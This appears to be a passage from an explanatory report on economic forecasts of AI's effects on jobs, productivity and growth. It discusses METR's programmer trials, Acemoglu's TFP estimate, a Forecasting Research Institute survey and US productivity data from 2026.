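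Unemployment is easier to measure. The rate was a little over 4% when Amodei spoke. Reaching 10% would take a rise of almost 6 percentage points, about three times the Federal Reserve's typical forecast error for the year after next. But a financial crisis could also cause such a rise, so a high rate alone would not show that he was right about AI. The rate also leaves out people who give up looking for work. Forecasts of labour force participation account for them instead.

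His two numbers are also separate forecasts. In a labour force of about 170 million, a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would put about 10 million more people out of work, and a rise to 20% would put about 27 million more out of work. If there are 20 million entry-level office jobs, losing half of them could raise unemployment to 10%, but only if nobody who lost one found other work. Reaching 20% would also require large job losses among experienced or manual workers.

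Announced layoffs have been small by comparison. Broady and colleagues cite a count of 300,749 job cuts that American employers announced from January to April 2026, for all reasons, which is less than 0.2% of jobs. However, employers can also shrink entry-level work by hiring fewer graduates, which a count of layoffs would miss.

Studies disagree about whether that has begun. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University examined records from a large American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. A few weeks later, Yale's Budget Lab reported no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole.

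Both findings can be true. Suppose an exposed occupation has 1 million workers, of whom 80,000 are aged 22 to 25. If employment falls by 13% in the young group and rises by 3% among everyone else, the occupation still grows by 1.7%. Broady and colleagues did not focus on young workers, so the same pattern could also reconcile their finding that exposed occupations gained jobs up to 2024 with the Stanford result.

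The disagreement about the cause is harder to resolve. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, which would have hurt young programmers even without AI. The Stanford team compared workers within the same firms to rule out problems that affect a whole company, but a firm that had hired too many junior programmers might cut those jobs first. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to employment records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. They measured adoption directly, while most American studies infer it from exposure, but their data cover only the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

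## Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity and growth

To forecast AI's effect on growth, economists have to estimate how many tasks people will use AI for and how much time or money it will save on each. Researchers can measure these savings by experiment. In 2025, one such experiment found the opposite of what its participants and two groups of experts had forecast.

### A trial with programmers

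In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment they ran for METR with 16 experienced open-source programmers. On average, the programmers had spent five years on their projects, which had more than a million lines of code.

Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random whether the programmer could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude that were among the best models of the time.

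The researchers also described the study in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and paid them for accurate forecasts.

| | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The 95% interval for the measured effect ran from 2% to 39% more time. Even at the bottom of that interval, the programmers' forecast was off by 26 percentage points and the economists' by 41. The raw averages showed a 34% slowdown, which the researchers adjusted because the tasks on which programmers could use AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts.

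The programmers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times whether or not they used AI. They were wrong about how AI would affect those times, and their estimates of its effect changed little after they finished the work.

Earlier studies may have misled the experts. One had found that AI cut the time for a coding task by 56%, but the task was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most programming and probably resembles many examples in a model's training data. Others had found that programmers with AI produced 14% to 51% more, measured by lines of code or changes submitted. AI can raise those counts by making code longer or splitting work into smaller pieces.

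Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when it didn't help. They also knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI's work was also unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

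Programmers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount to the majority who were new to it, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Both findings weaken the objection that the slowdown came from inexperience with the tool. It is harder to rule out that people who rely heavily on AI declined to take part. Some participants also found working with AI less tiring, so they may have accepted a slower pace.

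The trial is good evidence that the forecasts were wrong for these programmers and these tools. It is much weaker evidence about programmers who are starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising to them. All 88 experts were forecasting this single result, so their shared error does not establish that economists usually overestimate AI.

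### A follow-up with missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The trial included 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the returning programmers (with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

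The true savings were probably larger, because programmers withheld the tasks that AI helped with most. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others refused to take part. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, an average of 30%. If the programmer withholds three of the four tasks on which AI helps most from the experiment, the average saving on the remaining seven is 17%. Random assignment cannot correct this bias, because the withheld tasks are never assigned.

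Two other problems affected the tasks that remained. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Programmers using AI agents also often worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) made a stronger claim, that the data suggest newer models cause "material acceleration". The more cautious conclusion fits the intervals better. The programmers' original forecast of a 24% time saving lies inside the later interval for the returning group, so the forecast may have been wrong mainly about timing.

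Even a perfect measurement of time saved could mislead economists, because people choose different tasks once AI makes them faster. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, instead of how much faster they worked. If a researcher uses AI to build in one hour an interactive chart that would otherwise have taken ten, the speed-up is tenfold. But if the chart is worth only two hours of the researcher's time, the researcher would not have built it without AI, and creates only twice as much value in that hour.

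By July 2026, METR could cite self-reported productivity gains of about twofold from its own research and about fourfold from Anthropic's. Both organizations urged great caution about these figures, and the first trial is a good reason for it.

### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists usually measure the effect of a technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the amount of output per unit of labour and capital combined. It differs from labour productivity, which is output per hour worked and can rise simply because workers get more equipment. If labour receives a share s of income, then

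TFP growth = output growth − s × growth in hours − (1 − s) × growth in capital

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published one of the lowest well-known forecasts of AI's effect on TFP. It uses a simple formula:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect tasks making up 4.6% of the economy by value and cut their cost by an average of 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. In the same way, if the price of something that takes up 4.6% of a family's spending falls by 14.4%, the family can buy the same things as before for 0.66% less.

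Acemoglu calculated each input by multiplying two numbers. He started from an estimate that about 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, and assumed that using AI would be profitable on 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by an average of 27% on the tasks where people used it. Labour accounts for a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving on those tasks was 14.4%.

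Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, review Acemoglu's 2024 estimate alongside several others. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, roughly 7 to 19 times Acemoglu's figure. Their range depends on how widely companies adopt AI and what share of tasks is profitable to automate.

A figure of that size requires no unusual assumptions. The table starts with Acemoglu's inputs and then changes them to invented but plausible values.

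| Inputs | Tasks exposed | Profitable share | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| More tasks exposed | 40% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| More uses profitable | 20% | 80% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Larger saving | 20% | 23% | 20% | 0.9% |
| All three changes | 40% | 80% | 20% | 6.4% |

With all three changes, the gain is almost ten times Acemoglu's, or about 0.6 percentage points a year. The profitable share makes the most difference because it can rise the most from its starting value.

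That input also looks the most outdated. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where a company often had to pay for a system built for a single use. A general-purpose model can do many jobs without that expense. The estimate of exposed tasks is also old. It reflects what people thought models could do in 2023, while METR's tests in late 2026 included tasks that take a person a week.

The cost saving is harder to judge. METR's first trial would imply a negative saving for expert programmers using early-2025 tools, and its second is consistent with anything from a slight loss to a large gain. A forecaster who keeps the old estimate of the saving and updates only the two inputs that have clearly risen still has to assume that results from early chatbot experiments apply to work done by agents.

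Acemoglu's forecast covers the ten years to about 2034, so it is too early to know whether it is right. It could prove roughly accurate if companies adopt AI slowly, even though AI can already do more than he assumed.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula works for small changes but can be badly wrong for large ones. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half making goods and half providing care, and people want one unit of care with each unit of goods. At first each worker produces one unit, so the economy produces 50 of each. If AI makes the goods workers ten times as productive, only about 9 of them are needed to make goods. The rest can move to care, and the economy can produce about 91 units of each. Total output rises by only 82%, because people still want a unit of care with each unit of goods and care workers are no more productive than before.

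Economists call this a Baumol effect. Karger and colleagues cite Filippucci, Gal and Schief, who allowed for it and estimated a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points. The effect could restrain growth even after AI becomes much more capable, if some essential work still needs people.

Acemoglu's formula also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research. A one-off cost saving raises the level of output but stops adding to growth once it has taken full effect, while faster research could keep growth higher for as long as the speed-up lasts. Aghion and Bunel note that the gains they estimate are likely to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

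Forecasters who include this possibility can get far larger numbers. According to Karger and colleagues, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. In a model by Anton Korinek, productivity can grow by more than 18% a year. Such forecasts go well beyond anything in the historical record, so past data are little help in checking them.

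Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that generative AI could raise American labour productivity growth by about 1.5 points a year over ten years. Estimates for labour productivity and TFP are not directly comparable:

| Forecast | Extra growth per year, in percentage points | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | TFP |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | 0.25 to 0.6 | TFP |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 | TFP |
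| OECD | 0.4 to 1.3 | Labour productivity |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Labour productivity |

When TFP rises, investment becomes more profitable, so companies buy more equipment, which raises labour productivity further. In a standard model, the long-run gain in labour productivity equals the gain in TFP divided by labour's share of income. If that share is between 53% and 67%, Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points of labour productivity correspond to 0.8 to 1.0 points of TFP, which is within Aghion and Bunel's range. This conversion cuts the gap with Acemoglu's forecast by about half, but Goldman Sachs's figure is still more than ten times his.

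The Goldman Sachs forecast is also hard to score because its ten-year period begins when adoption becomes widespread, and it gives no date for that. If growth is disappointing in 2030, the bank's economists could reasonably say that the period had barely begun.

### What five groups expect

Most of these estimates do not explicitly address the pace of AI progress. Karger and colleagues asked about it separately in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or research AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

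Respondents first forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, taking everything into account. They then gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030 and forecast the economy again under each. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

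The average economist gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47%, and the slow one 39%. These are probabilities that each scenario will best match the world, unlike the panel forecasts from 2025 that were predicted vote shares. Superforecasters were slightly more cautious, giving moderate and rapid progress a combined 55%, compared with 61% for economists.

Yet the median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by only 2.5% a year. Karger and colleagues compare this with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The half-point difference from the medium-run forecast is as large as the low end of Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

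If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% in 2050, with an 80% range of 1.0% to 7.0%. The economists therefore think that growth with rapid progress could still be slower than official forecasters expect without it. AI and policy experts are somewhat more optimistic, so the figure for all experts is around 4%.

The rapid scenario cannot account for much of the 2.5%. If the medians are treated as averages, which is only roughly right, a 14% chance of 3.5% growth contributes 0.49 percentage points. Growth in the other scenarios must then average about 2.3% to produce 2.5% overall. So economists seem to expect growth above the official forecasts even if AI progress is slow or moderate.

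Growth of 3.5% would also require a larger rise in productivity than that figure suggests. In the rapid scenario, economists expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, and attribute about half of the fall to AI. A decline of that size would reduce labour force growth by roughly half a percentage point a year, so output per worker would have to grow that much faster to achieve the same overall growth.

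Economists gave several reasons for expecting highly capable AI to have such a small effect on growth. Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and personal computers, took decades to raise productivity. Power plants and data centres take years to build, the population is ageing, and some work will still depend on people. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

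### Where the economists disagree

Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run growth forecasts differed mostly because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expected AI to progress at different speeds.

Disagreement about how much rapid AI progress would raise growth can separate economists' forecasts more than disagreement about how likely it is. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and another gives it 30%, but both expect growth of 3.5% if it happens and 2.3% otherwise. Their overall forecasts differ by 0.24 percentage points. Now suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 14% chance and expect the same growth without it, but one expects 1% growth with it and the other 7%. Their forecasts differ by 0.84 percentage points.

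If this is right, better forecasts of benchmarks and time horizons would do little to reduce disagreement among economists. But the method may overstate how much of that disagreement is about economics. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who accept the same scenario can still expect very different AI progress over the following 20 years, and the calculation would count that as a disagreement about economics. The "rapid" scenario also covers everything from AI that narrowly beats people at most tasks to AI that far surpasses them.

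The probabilities may already be out of date, because the survey closed in February 2026, before METR reported models finishing week-long tasks and before AI solved two Millennium Prize problems. Slow progress now looks less than 39% likely, at least in software and mathematics. The results are weaker evidence about robots and about whether AI can be as reliable as a person, both of which also matter to the scenarios.

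Nobody can score the growth forecasts until data for 2030 arrive, and even then one year's growth will be weak evidence of their accuracy. Official forecasts of average growth over five years have typically missed by about one percentage point, twice the difference between 2.5% and 2.0% growth.

### The computer boom

Computers are a recent precedent for a technology that changed the trend in productivity growth. American labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s. Growth then roughly doubled for about a decade as companies made and used far more computers, and slowed again around 2005. The Forecasting Research Institute cites an estimate by Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh that growth in total factor productivity (TFP) rose by 0.6 percentage points during the late-1990s boom.

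In the late 1990s, official forecasters expected productivity growth to stay near its old, slower rate, but it rose. After 2005 growth slowed, and for years they continued to forecast more than occurred. These errors matter because ten years of 3% growth leave output per hour 16% higher than ten years of 1.5% growth.

Each mistake came from a sensible method. Productivity is noisy, so a forecaster who changed the long-run forecast after every good year would usually be wrong. But a forecaster who waits for more evidence recognises a real change several years late. Forecasters who extend the recent trend in AI's economic effects face the same choice and have a much shorter record to work from.

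The boom also helps show how large the AI forecasts are. Acemoglu's figure is about a ninth of the TFP gain that Jorgenson and Stiroh associated with computers, while Aghion and Bunel's range runs from just below that gain to twice as much. For the rapid scenario, the economists forecast growth like that of a good past decade, such as 1992 to 2001, when the United States last had ten years of growth above 3.5%.

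But the precedent cannot show when a boost from AI would begin. Companies had used computers for decades before the boom, which supports economists who expect a long delay. The delay could be shorter this time, because people have taken up chatbots much faster than they took up computers, and AI itself can help companies adapt to it.

### Productivity in late 2026

Recent US data look encouraging. Labour productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as output grew at a rate of 3.7% and hours worked grew by 0.1%, according to official figures reported in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over the year to that quarter, productivity rose by 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026).

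Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The difference of 0.7 percentage points is about what Aghion and Bunel expect from AI, but the later period began almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) also gives an average of 2.1% since 1947, so growth may have returned to normal after an unusually weak period.

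Annual productivity figures don't track AI progress closely either. US productivity rose by 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, according to CME Group's summary of the first estimates for 2025. Growth was faster in 2024, although AI agents could do much less that year.

Quarterly figures are weak evidence for a productivity revival, though the Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) describes much discussion of one. The official estimate of productivity growth for the second quarter of 2026 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% within three months. Because these are annual rates, revising the level of output by less than 0.2% is enough to cause such a change. Quartz (2026) reported a downward revision, in which officials cut their estimate of first-quarter economic growth from 2.0% to 1.6% and lowered their productivity estimate with it.

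Weak hiring also makes it harder to link productivity growth to AI. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics attributes the slow growth in hours worked to weak hiring and a labour force that is barely growing. Productivity rises whenever output grows faster than hours worked, whether employers are replacing workers with AI or can't find anyone to hire.

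Building AI also raises output, apart from any gains from using it. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, with investment in computers and related equipment up 37.4%. Chip imports offset part of this in the growth figures. A country can add a great deal of output by building data centres before anyone knows whether the AI they run makes other companies more productive.

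TFP is a better measure for this purpose because it subtracts the contribution of capital. Suppose labour receives 60% of income, hours grow by 0.4%, capital by 3% and output by 2.4%. Labour productivity then grows by 2.0% and TFP by about 1.0%. If an investment boom raises capital growth to 5% and output growth to 3.2%, labour productivity grows by 2.8%, but TFP still grows by about 1.0%. Someone looking only at output per hour would mistake the effect of extra investment for a faster improvement in efficiency.

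Even with perfect data, small effects would take a long time to detect. Suppose productivity growth varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and economists know exactly what the trend would have been without AI. The table shows how long AI's effect would take to reach twice the standard error of average growth, a common threshold for telling an effect from noise.

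| AI's effect on annual growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.07 points | About 800 |
| 0.5 points | 16 |
| 1.0 point | 4 |
| 1.5 points | About 2 |

An effect as large as the one Goldman Sachs forecast could therefore become visible in growth figures within a few years of starting. Growth figures could never confirm Acemoglu's forecast, because an effect that small would look the same as no effect. Detecting an effect is harder in a real economy than in this example, because good and bad years come in clusters and nobody knows what the growth trend would be without AI.
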